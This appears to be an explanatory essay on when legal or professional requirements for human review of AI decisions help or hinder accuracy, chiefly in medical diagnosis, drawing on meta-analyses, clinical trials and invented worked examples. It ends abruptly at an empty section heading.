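# When Insisting on Human Control Delays Useful Automation

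## What it means to require a human decision

A human decision requirement is a law, professional norm or contract under which a person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. For example, a doctor has to sign a prescription before a pharmacist fills it, and a judge has to pass a sentence. Such requirements drew little attention until machines could make the decisions instead. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty government policies that require some human involvement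 in algorithmic decisions.

Supporters of rules that require a human decision see them as protection. Critics answer that a useful system helps nobody while it waits for someone to sign off. Both can be right about different decisions, and they often use the same words for quite different arrangements.

### In the loop, on the loop, alone

The word "loop" comes from robotics, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the motor changes what the sensor reads. A human operator can sit somewhere on that circuit. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the image to early diagrams of remotely supervised machines. The word is still used for decisions about loans and diagnoses, although they object that these usually have no such return path.

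*Human in the loop* means a person approves each case before anything happens. *Human on the loop* means the machine acts while a person monitors it and can step in. *AI acting alone* means the system decides a case without a person reviewing it first; other writers call this "out of the loop" or "off the loop".

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints and criticises in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level seven it acts and then informs the human, and at level ten it ignores the human. If the person is distracted and doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

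The difference between a machine with a human "on the loop" and one acting "alone" is smaller than the terms suggest. When someone monitors a thousand cases and steps in on three, the machine has in practice decided the other 997.

### One pathway, four steps

Most real decisions have several parts, though people tend to talk as if a person is either in a decision or out of it. Shneiderman describes a later refinement of the ten levels that splits any automated task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In medicine, these four stages are roughly scanning, measuring, diagnosing and treating.

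*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department with a suspected brain bleed. A CT scanner produces the images, and software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the highlighted images and decides whether there is a bleed, and a medical team treats any bleed they find. Here people have handed most of the measuring to machines but kept the diagnosis and the treatment. Another hospital might let software clear the plainly normal scans without human review and send the rest to a radiologist, which would hand over part of the diagnosis too.

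The phrase "a human in the loop" covers many different arrangements. If each of the four steps can have a human in the loop, a human on the loop or AI acting alone, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible designs. Only 16 have no human in the loop at any step, so a hospital could claim "a human in the loop" under the other 65, including one where a technician approves the scan settings and no doctor ever looks at the result. Wilson and colleagues call the loose use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and this count tends to support their criticism.

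### Control over a case and control over a system

The main distinction in this subject is between two kinds of human control. *Case-level control* is authority over each decision, such as one about a particular scan, patient or loan. *System-level control* is authority over whether, where and under what limits a system runs, exercised through tests, audits and the power to stop it.

Gaube and colleagues make much the same distinction between two kinds of oversight. A radiologist exercises real-time oversight by correcting an error in an AI-written report on one patient, while a designer exercises systemic oversight by noticing that the model's accuracy is drifting over many patients and retraining it. They add a compliance layer, such as a hospital officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls authority at this higher level "human-in-command",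 and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "over the loop".

A car's airbag has no case-level control, because there is no time for anyone to approve its deployment. Shneiderman puts airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes in a class of devices where the computer has to act by itself, so people have to design them with extreme care, test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use. Few people would say that this puts cars outside human control.

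The reverse arrangement also exists. A radiologist might have to sign every report that a tool drafts but be unable to switch the tool off, adjust its threshold or see its error record. She would have nominal case-level control and no system-level control. Gaube and colleagues warn about designs like this, which make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

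Much of the dispute about human control comes from confusing control over individual decisions with control over the whole system. "Humans must stay in control of medical AI" may mean that a doctor signs each scan, or that regulators license the tool and hospitals audit it. When a critic attacks the signing and a defender defends the licensing, they are arguing about different things. Someone can want strict system-level control without requiring a signature on each scan. Crootof and colleagues find a version of this confusion in lawmaking, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers worry that an algorithm lacks some human capacity, so they insert a human into the individual decision and leave the design of the combined system alone. Crootof and colleagues advise regulating the whole system,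 including the person.

System-level control does not fully replace human approval of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that review of aggregate performance scales well but detects individual harm late. If an audit in March finds that a tool missed bleeds in January, the finding comes too late to help January's patients. The same text recommends layering oversight by stakes, with a person approving individual cases only above some value or for vulnerable groups. For AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks, it calls approval of each action "impossible by construction".

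### Four reasons for the requirement

Defenders of human decision requirements usually appeal to safety, accountability, trust or dignity. The safety argument is that a person catches the machine's mistakes, and the accountability argument is that someone identifiable has to answer for the outcome. The trust argument is that patients and citizens may accept a decision from a person that they would refuse from a machine. The dignity argument is that someone facing a grave decision is owed consideration by another human being. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human, including slowing a process down and the "warm body" role, in which the person is there to preserve a job.

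Evidence affects these reasons differently. The claim that a human decision is safer is empirical, and it fails for any decision where measurement shows that the person's involvement makes outcomes worse. Accountability depends on arrangements that people can change, since a legislature could make a manufacturer or a hospital answerable instead of the clinician who signed off on the decision.

Trust is harder to assess as a reason to require a human decision. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) reports experiments in which patients were willing to give up better care to have a human decide. Lobel, a law professor, treats this as a bias that the law should help correct, and suspects that requiring human decisions strengthens it by implying that the machine is dangerous. She may be right, but a patient who avoids an automated clinic does not benefit from its accuracy, so the preference matters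 even if it is mistaken.

The dignity argument for human decisions hardly depends on accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people raise emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and perhaps never will be, and that heavy reliance on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. They also say that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Together, these claims support having a person make the decision much more than they support requiring a person only to check the algorithm's output.

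According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision, found each inadequate, and proposed instead a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. His proposal is most persuasive where people agree on what "better" means. Later events usually show whether a doctor or program was right about a bleed on a brain scan, for example, but there is no such check on a child custody ruling.

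### Human-centred design

Human-centred design means building AI to strengthen people's abilities and keep them in charge, rather than to replace them. Several AI researchers were calling for something like it by 2018. The best-known version comes from Shneiderman, who became prominent in the 1980s for his work on how people operate computers through screens. A largely hostile New Atlantis review of his later book quotes his aim as "not to replace people but to empower them".

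His main proposal is to replace the ten-level scale, on which more automation always means less human control, with two separate axes, one for automation and one for human control. He argues that designers should usually aim high on both. One of his examples is a surgical robot, which automates a great deal and lets the surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could.

Shneiderman does not require a person to approve everything. His diagram leaves a region for full computer control, where action has to be fast, and another for full human control, where people value the activity itself, as with playing the piano. It also marks two danger zones, excessive automation and excessive human control. Excessive human control "allows people to make deadly mistakes", and he recommends devices to prevent them, such as interlocks that stop a drunk driver from starting a car. He expects that as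 tasks become standardised, as with lifts, computers can take over more of them. People disagree about whether the wider movement has kept that balance or has come to romanticise human limits.

### The two errors

Anyone who sets a requirement for human decisions can remove the person too early or keep the person too long. These two mistakes correspond to Shneiderman's danger zones.

His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. Two aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Errors of this kind have identifiable victims, and investigators can usually name the decision that went wrong.

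Keeping the person too long means that people go without the benefit of a useful system, a loss economists would call the *opportunity cost of delay*. Most of the people harmed by the delay cannot be identified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians misread 500 of 10,000 scans and a machine misreads 300, and that 200 scans defeat both. Switching to the machine harms 100 patients whose scans a clinician would have read correctly, and spares 300 whose scans a clinician would have misread. Each of the 100 has a file, and an expert who can testify that any competent radiologist would have seen the problem. The 300 never learn that they were spared. If the hospital does not switch, those 300 are harmed, and each case looks like ordinary medical error or bad luck. No investigator records the absence of software as the cause. Overall, not switching harms 200 more patients, which becomes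 clear only when someone compares the two error rates.

There are exceptions. A patient who dies on a waiting list has a name, though the death certificate will give the disease.

Lobel thinks this asymmetry has distorted the law. She argues that debates about AI focus on how often machines fail without comparing them with humans, and she blames status quo bias (the preference for whatever is already in place) and loss aversion (the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains). She wants policymakers to weigh the harms of keeping current practices alongside the risks of change, and in some cases to require automation. Her best precedent is from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Her claims about medicine are broader, and her short essay gives them limited support.

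Bias explains only some of the caution about automation. A software fault can recur wherever the software runs, so it can harm more patients than one clinician's bad habit. Shneiderman cites the "flash crashes" in financial markets, in which trading algorithms caused billions of dollars of losses within minutes. A system's benefit is also only an estimate until the system is in use, and that estimate often comes from the people who want to sell it.

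### Meehl's comparison

Psychologists were arguing about this long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota asked whether an expert who thinks over a set of facts about a person predicts better than a formula that combines the same facts mechanically. He found about 20 studies that had compared the two. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula equalled or beat the expert in every one, once they had corrected a single study that Meehl had scored for the clinicians.

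The formulas were often crude. For a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

Later reviews mostly supported Meehl, some more strongly than others. Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies of health and human behaviour, counting a difference only if it was large enough to matter, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies the clinician had more information than the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues,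 put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

Grove and Meehl wanted to count ties in the formula's favor because it is generally cheaper. Meehl had once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. Scoring ties this way is fair if only accuracy and cost matter, but someone who cares about dignity or accountability would score them differently.

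The tradition also fits the four-step pathway better than its reputation suggests. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a formula correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while psychiatrists identified 52%. But most of the formula's 30 items were themselves clinical judgments, some of them highly interpretive, so the psychiatrists still gathered the evidence that the formula combined. Comparing experts with formulas also does not show what happens when an expert reviews a formula's answer and may override it, which is the arrangement that most current requirements create.

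Meehl asked which method predicts better. Requiring a human decision raises wider questions about which decisions a person should have to make, what evidence should justify imposing or lifting that requirement, and who bears the burden.

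## When a human check improves a decision and when it worsens it

A person who reviews a machine's answer can approve it or override it with her own. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what clinical AI produces (BMJ, 2026). Whether this review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the machine is right and on two habits of the reviewer.

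### The arithmetic of one reviewer

Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at every answer. She corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *d* of the right ones by replacing them with wrong ones. The right answers that survive her review make up *a*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the wrong answers that she repairs make up (1 − *a*)*c*. So

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

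Compared with the AI acting alone, her review adds (1 − *a*)*c* and takes away *ad*. It therefore helps only if

*c*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. It equals 4 when the AI is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 99%, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one before her checks improve accuracy.

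A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers (*c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.03) can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 200 errors. She corrects 100 of them and spoils 24 of the 800 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 87.6%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she corrects 25 of the 50 errors and spoils an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.65%. Her review lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 94.3% of the time.

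A human check raises accuracy when overrides correct more errors than they introduce. A hospital could test this by following up only the cases where a doctor overruled the software, provided the correct answers in those cases eventually become known.

If the reviewer ignores the machine and decides every case from scratch, joint accuracy is simply her own accuracy. In the earlier example of an invented hospital, clinicians misread 500 of 10,000 scans and the machine misreads 300, including 200 that the clinicians also misread. A clinician who rereads every scan corrects 100 of the machine's errors but spoils 300 of its 9,700 correct readings, which leaves 9,500 correct, the same as with no machine. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on it, but only by choosing well when to override it.

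### How readily to override

A reviewer who overrides on slight doubt catches more errors, but also overturns more correct answers, than one who waits for strong evidence. The table gives invented figures for one reviewer with three different habits and the resulting joint accuracy.

| Reviewer's habit | *c* | *d* | AI right 80% | AI right 95% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides on slight doubt | 0.70 | 0.15 | 82.00% | 84.25% | 84.85% |
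| Overrides on moderate evidence | 0.50 | 0.03 | 87.60% | 94.65% | 96.53% |
| Overrides only on strong evidence | 0.20 | 0.004 | 83.68% | 95.62% | 98.80% |

Overruling on moderate evidence works best with the 80% machine. With the 95% machine, only the reviewer most reluctant to overrule improves decisions, and with the 99% machine, all three reviewers make decisions worse. Reviewers should therefore require stronger evidence before overruling a better machine.

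An auditor who looks only at how often reviewers override the machine will have trouble telling a useful reviewer from a careless one. The reluctant reviewer changes about 1.4% of the answers from the machine that is 95% accurate, and her final answers are more accurate than the machine's. A colleague who approves nearly everything without looking and changes an occasional answer at random could have much the same override rate.

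### Unequal errors, and accuracy that varies

The formula so far treats all errors as equally bad. If they differ, each side needs a weight, and the condition becomes

*c*/*d* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (harm of a spoiled answer ÷ harm of a corrected error)

With the 95% machine, the moderate reviewer repairs 25 errors and introduces 28.5 per 1,000 cases. The check breaks even if the errors she repairs are on average 14% more harmful than those she introduces. That condition is easy to meet if she mostly catches missed bleeds and mostly adds false alarms. With the 99% machine, the errors she repairs must be about six times as harmful. Weighting errors by harm can also make her check look worse, for instance if she typically errs by dismissing correct alarms. A hospital therefore needs *c* and *d* separately for the machine's alarms and for its all-clears, since one overall accuracy figure doesn't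 show the difference.

A tool's accuracy also varies from case to case. Suppose the 95% machine is right on 70% of the tenth of cases where it is least confident and on about 97.8% of the rest. If the moderate reviewer checks only that tenth, she raises its accuracy from 70% to 82.9%, and overall accuracy rises to about 96.3%. If she checks every case, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.65%. The gain from checking only the least confident tenth shrinks if those cases are also harder for her, which is likely for some kinds of scan.

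Finally, *c* and *d* can change as the machine improves. Developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, so the remaining errors are harder for a person to spot, and *c* falls. People who rarely see a mistake also look less closely, which lowers *c* and probably *d* too. If both fall by half, the ratio between them stays the same, so a harmful check remains harmful but does less damage. With the 95% machine, joint accuracy would be about 94.8%. A reviewer who approves everything has *c* = *d* = 0 and doesn't change accuracy. Her review still takes time, and it would catch no errors if the machine broke.

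### Accepting wrong answers, rejecting right ones

Two well-known tendencies make human checks worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong, lowers *c*, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's answer when it is right, raises *d*.

Automation bias comes partly from boredom. Watching for rare failures takes sustained attention, which is hardest to keep up when a system has worked well for months. The bias also comes from anchoring, because a person who has seen an answer tends to look for evidence that supports it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

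Algorithm aversion has its own causes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes physicians who often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impression, and suggests that clinical experience may make them more resistant. According to the same article, a doctor can reject correct outputs while accepting incorrect ones that fit what she already believed. She would then have a low *c* and a high *d*, the worst combination.

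Warning reviewers against one tendency is likely to strengthen the other. If a hospital tells its doctors to be more sceptical of the software, they will probably correct more of its errors but also change more of its right answers to wrong ones, as in the higher rows of the table above. To improve the ratio of corrected errors to spoiled answers, reviewers need some way to tell the software's good answers from its bad ones.

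Correct answers can also be lost because a person and a machine that learned from similar examples may fail on the same cases. If they do, *c* is low however alert the person is.

### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74, from between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

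On average, human–AI pairs did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Which of these two numbers matters depends on what the law allows. Vaccaro and colleagues say the comparison with people alone is useful where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A hospital that must keep a doctor in the decision needs to know whether the tool helps the doctor, and it usually does. A legislator deciding whether to impose that requirement also has to look at the other comparison, because the rule itself would prevent AI from acting alone.

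The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is evidence about almost exactly the arrangement that most requirements for human control create.

In one study in the sample, the participant pool, the screen layout and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed. The AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At 73% accuracy, the formula's threshold is only 2.7. To reach 90%, the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong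 one. The people judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, had no significant effect on average. The kind of task mattered more. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They tended to do better when they wrote or drew something (*g* = 0.19), though there were too few studies to be sure. Pairs also did better on average in three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

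These results vary widely between studies, and many participants were crowdworkers or students doing short tasks online. The studies show what tends to happen when researchers show people an AI's answer, and a hospital that tried hard might do considerably better.

### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this is the weak point of the literature. They recorded how each of the same 74 studies was run. In the typical experiment, participants came for a single session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 studies included conditions that told people the correct answer after each case.

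When people got feedback on outcomes, human-AI pairs slightly outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12). Without it, they did worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained itself, and *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This makes sense because an explanation may sound persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

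The evidence is thin, as Berger and colleagues say. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may differ in other ways, and the finding on combining feedback with explanations rests on 24 effect sizes. Still, the evidence affects what one can conclude from the meta-analysis, because poor *c* and *d* could partly result from how people work with a tool, and a hospital can change that.

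This offers limited support for current practice, because many reviewers work without feedback. A radiologist who overrules the software may never learn how the patient fared, or may learn only months later. Berger and colleagues note that learning suffers when feedback is late or noisy. Ordinary review may therefore resemble the experiments with discouraging results more than those with encouraging ones, and a rule meant to make reviewers useful would have to ensure that they learn the outcomes.

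### Clinicians

Results in medicine are similar. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's answer together than when they first made up their own minds, which casts some doubt on the common advice to form a judgment before consulting the AI.

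*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives a small example of how a language model's suggestions can help less experienced doctors. In the study, 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels of experience, worked through five cases each. Before they saw the model's suggestions, the specialists clearly outscored the others. Afterwards the researchers detected no difference between the levels, although with groups this small they could have missed a moderate one.

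A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues started much of the current argument. Doctors diagnosed written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with the usual reference sources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' scores. GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors who had access to it, and its median score was 92%, against 74% for doctors with the usual sources. The researchers suggested that the doctors had too little practice at prompting the model. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), from BMJ Digital Health & AI, treats results like this as undermining the old expectation in medical informatics about what a person and a computer achieve together, but acknowledges that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

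Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using the same cases and scoring. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 to act as a discussion partner. The doctor and the model each analysed a case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Of the seventy doctors who took part, some saw the model's view first and others gave their own first.

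Doctors using the usual sources scored 75%. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, so the design of the check matters. But neither group that saw the model's opinion beat the model alone, which scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The difference between these groups and the model was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 answers from the model, so the trial can't show that they performed equally well.

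The trial also shows how individual doctors revised their own answers because of the machine's opinion, which is the reverse of the formula. On the final diagnosis and next steps, marked out of four, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The gains were also larger on average, adding up to 102 points against 13 points lost. Clinicians who worry that AI will lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis have some reason to, but in this trial that was the less common outcome.

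The order also affected the model's list of diagnoses, which is of little use as a second opinion if it only repeats the doctor's view. When the model answered first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of the sampled cases. When it was given the doctor's answer first, this rose to 48%, despite instructions to disregard that answer.

A person and a machine together sometimes do better than the machine alone. In 2025 Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues reported a study of 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Resident physicians improved after they saw a ranked list of diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, the strongest of five models. The researchers also gave the doctors' lists to the models. With the pooled lists of several doctors, the models put the correct diagnosis first more often than they did alone. With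 one doctor's list, a model sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

This is evidence for complementarity, though from a small sample and with residents rather than consultants. It is weaker support for keeping a human in the loop, because the people supplied information and the machine gave the answer without anyone approving it. Berger and colleagues mention a related finding, that complementarity is well documented when a formula combines separate human and machine judgments. But evidence that people add knowledge doesn't show that they should have the last word, which is what a human decision requirement gives them.

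Little is settled about how well clinicians work with large language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 for their review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, doctors with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than doctors without one, but a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. Using a model did not change time spent overall. Clinicians produced better documentation with a model, yet factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%, which suggests that many errors in drafted notes got past the people checking them. In studies that also tested the model alone, the clinician and model together did not always do better.

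### When the machine goes wrong

A defender of the human check can fairly object that all this assumes the software is working properly. Much of the case for a reviewer is that she is there in case the software fails because of a bad update, a faulty sensor or a new kind of patient. The rule for *a* = 0.95 doesn't apply if *a* has dropped to 0.5 without anyone noticing.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In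 the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, while the other half had to commit to their own answer before seeing it, a technique known as cognitive forcing.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, where the AI alone scored 90%, to 58% in the last. By the formula, participants in the first block must have wrongly overridden roughly 10% to 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so joint accuracy equals *c*, and people corrected 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% that random guessing would correct on a yes-or-no question.

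In the three blocks where the AI was failing, the doctors did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. Their review therefore gave patients some protection from the failing AI, but the patients would have been better off if the doctors had switched it off. Only 6 of the 48 doctors reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked explicitly about changes.

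People who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's scored 52% in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unaided accuracy had stayed steady, but they lost confidence in their own accuracy faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

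I would be wrong to call this simple gullibility, someone might say on the participants' behalf, and there is something to it.

A doctor who believes that a tool is right 96% of the time, and knows that she is right perhaps 80% of the time, should defer to it in most disagreements. The participants reasoned from a false accuracy figure, and because nobody told them the correct answers, they had little basis for correcting it.

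Their one clue was how often they disagreed with the machine. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and her errors are independent of the machine's. She will disagree with a 90% accurate machine in 26% of cases, with a 50% accurate machine in half of them, and with a machine that is always wrong in 80%. One doctor with ten cases may not notice the change, but a hospital that logs first impressions from many doctors could see it quickly, without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. Cognitive forcing is therefore useful even if it doesn't improve individual decisions, because it produces the record needed for system-level control. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

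The experiment was limited to a laboratory task that tested one narrow skill, with no patient to examine, and the collapse was far more abrupt than most real faults. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have affected performance, though unaided accuracy held up. Practice with real outcomes might also have changed the results.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) concludes from the trial that organisations should plant known errors among the cases and measure how often reviewers catch them. This test would measure *c* but not *d*, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test also needs planted correct answers, in roughly the proportion that reviewers meet in practice, because people probably behave differently when errors are common.

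### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may lose skill once a machine does the task, which is called deskilling. The most commonly cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors at several centres performed without AI, before and after their centres had introduced it. The doctors detected precancerous growths less often afterwards. Because the study was observational, other changes at the centres, such as workload or the mix of patients, could explain some of the decline.

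People draw opposite conclusions from this finding. Some argue that if using the tool reduces the skill that makes the reviewer's check worthwhile, the safeguard weakens the longer the tool is in use. With an AI that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of its correct answers, the check helps as long as she corrects more than 27% of its errors. If she starts at 50%, joint accuracy is 92.3%. If her skill fades until she corrects 25%, joint accuracy is 89.8%. The hospital would then do better without her review, but a rule that nobody revisits would still require it.

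The other side argues that hospitals should protect doctors' skills because someone has to do the work unaided when software fails, a network goes down or a patient is unlike any the developers had data on. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking doctors for an independent assessment first may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time and did not improve accuracy in their trial.

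Both arguments can be sound, because reviewing and practising are separate activities. A doctor who approves a machine's answers all day gets little practice at reaching her own, so requiring her to sign off every case is a poor way to maintain her skill. Working unaided on a small share of cases would maintain it more directly, just as airline pilots stay in practice by flying without the autopilot. But if a doctor who is right 85% of the time handles 5% of cases alone, in place of a machine that is right 95% of the time, there will be about 5 extra errors in every 1,000 cases. Showing her the machine's answer after she has committed to her own would prevent some of these, if she has learned when to change her mind.

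## When human review limits how many patients are served

Accuracy figures describe only reviewed cases. When every case needs a specialist and specialists are scarce, some patients' cases go unreviewed, and those patients don't appear in any error rate.

A faster machine does not shorten this queue by itself. If a radiologist must approve each scan and needs ten minutes to do it, she finishes six an hour, however quickly the software produces its answer. Let *R* be the number of readings that a clinic's specialists can do in a week, and *s* the share of cases that the machine settles alone. Then

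most patients the clinic can serve in a week = *R* / (1 − *s*)

When a specialist reviews every case, *s* is zero and the limit is *R*. A clinic can raise the limit by letting the machine settle some cases, or by shortening each reading, which raises *R* while a specialist still reviews every case.

### A backlog, with invented numbers

Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 scans a week, of which six on average show disease, and its specialists can read 800. If the 200 unread scans are random, about 1.2 patients with the disease join the queue each week. After a year, 10,400 scans are waiting, which would take the specialists 13 weeks to read, and about 62 of them show disease.

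Now suppose software clears the 600 lowest-risk scans without a specialist, missing 0.2 diseased patients per 1,000 scans it clears. The specialists read the other 400 and have time to spare. The number of diseased patients whose scans no specialist has read properly falls from 1.2 a week to 0.12, or about one every eight weeks.

This result depends mostly on the shortage of readers. If the specialists could read all 1,000 scans, nobody would be waiting, and clearing 600 by machine would save time but add as many as 0.12 missed patients a week. Accuracy matters less, since the software would have to miss 2 patients per 1,000 cleared scans, ten times the assumed rate, to leave as many undetected as the queue does.

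The specialists also miss some disease in the scans they read. If they miss 15% of it, the total number of patients with undetected disease falls from about 1.9 a week to 1.0, a smaller proportional reduction than if they missed none.

The clinic could instead use the software to clear only the 200 safest scans and have the specialists keep reading 800. The software would then miss at most 0.04 patients a week. The shortage therefore justifies clearing only 200 scans without a specialist, and the clinic needs another reason to clear the remaining 400, such as freeing staff to treat people.

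Software also has to receive the images and be able to read them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, an old coding error kept 29.1% of women's images from the AI, which could not read 10.4% of the remaining exams. At those failure rates, the invented clinic's software would clear about 381 scans a week and leave 619 for the specialists, who could manage that number. But if the clinic had cut its staff to cover only the 400 readings a week it seemed to need, 219 scans a week would go unread.

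### Spinal scans in Singapore

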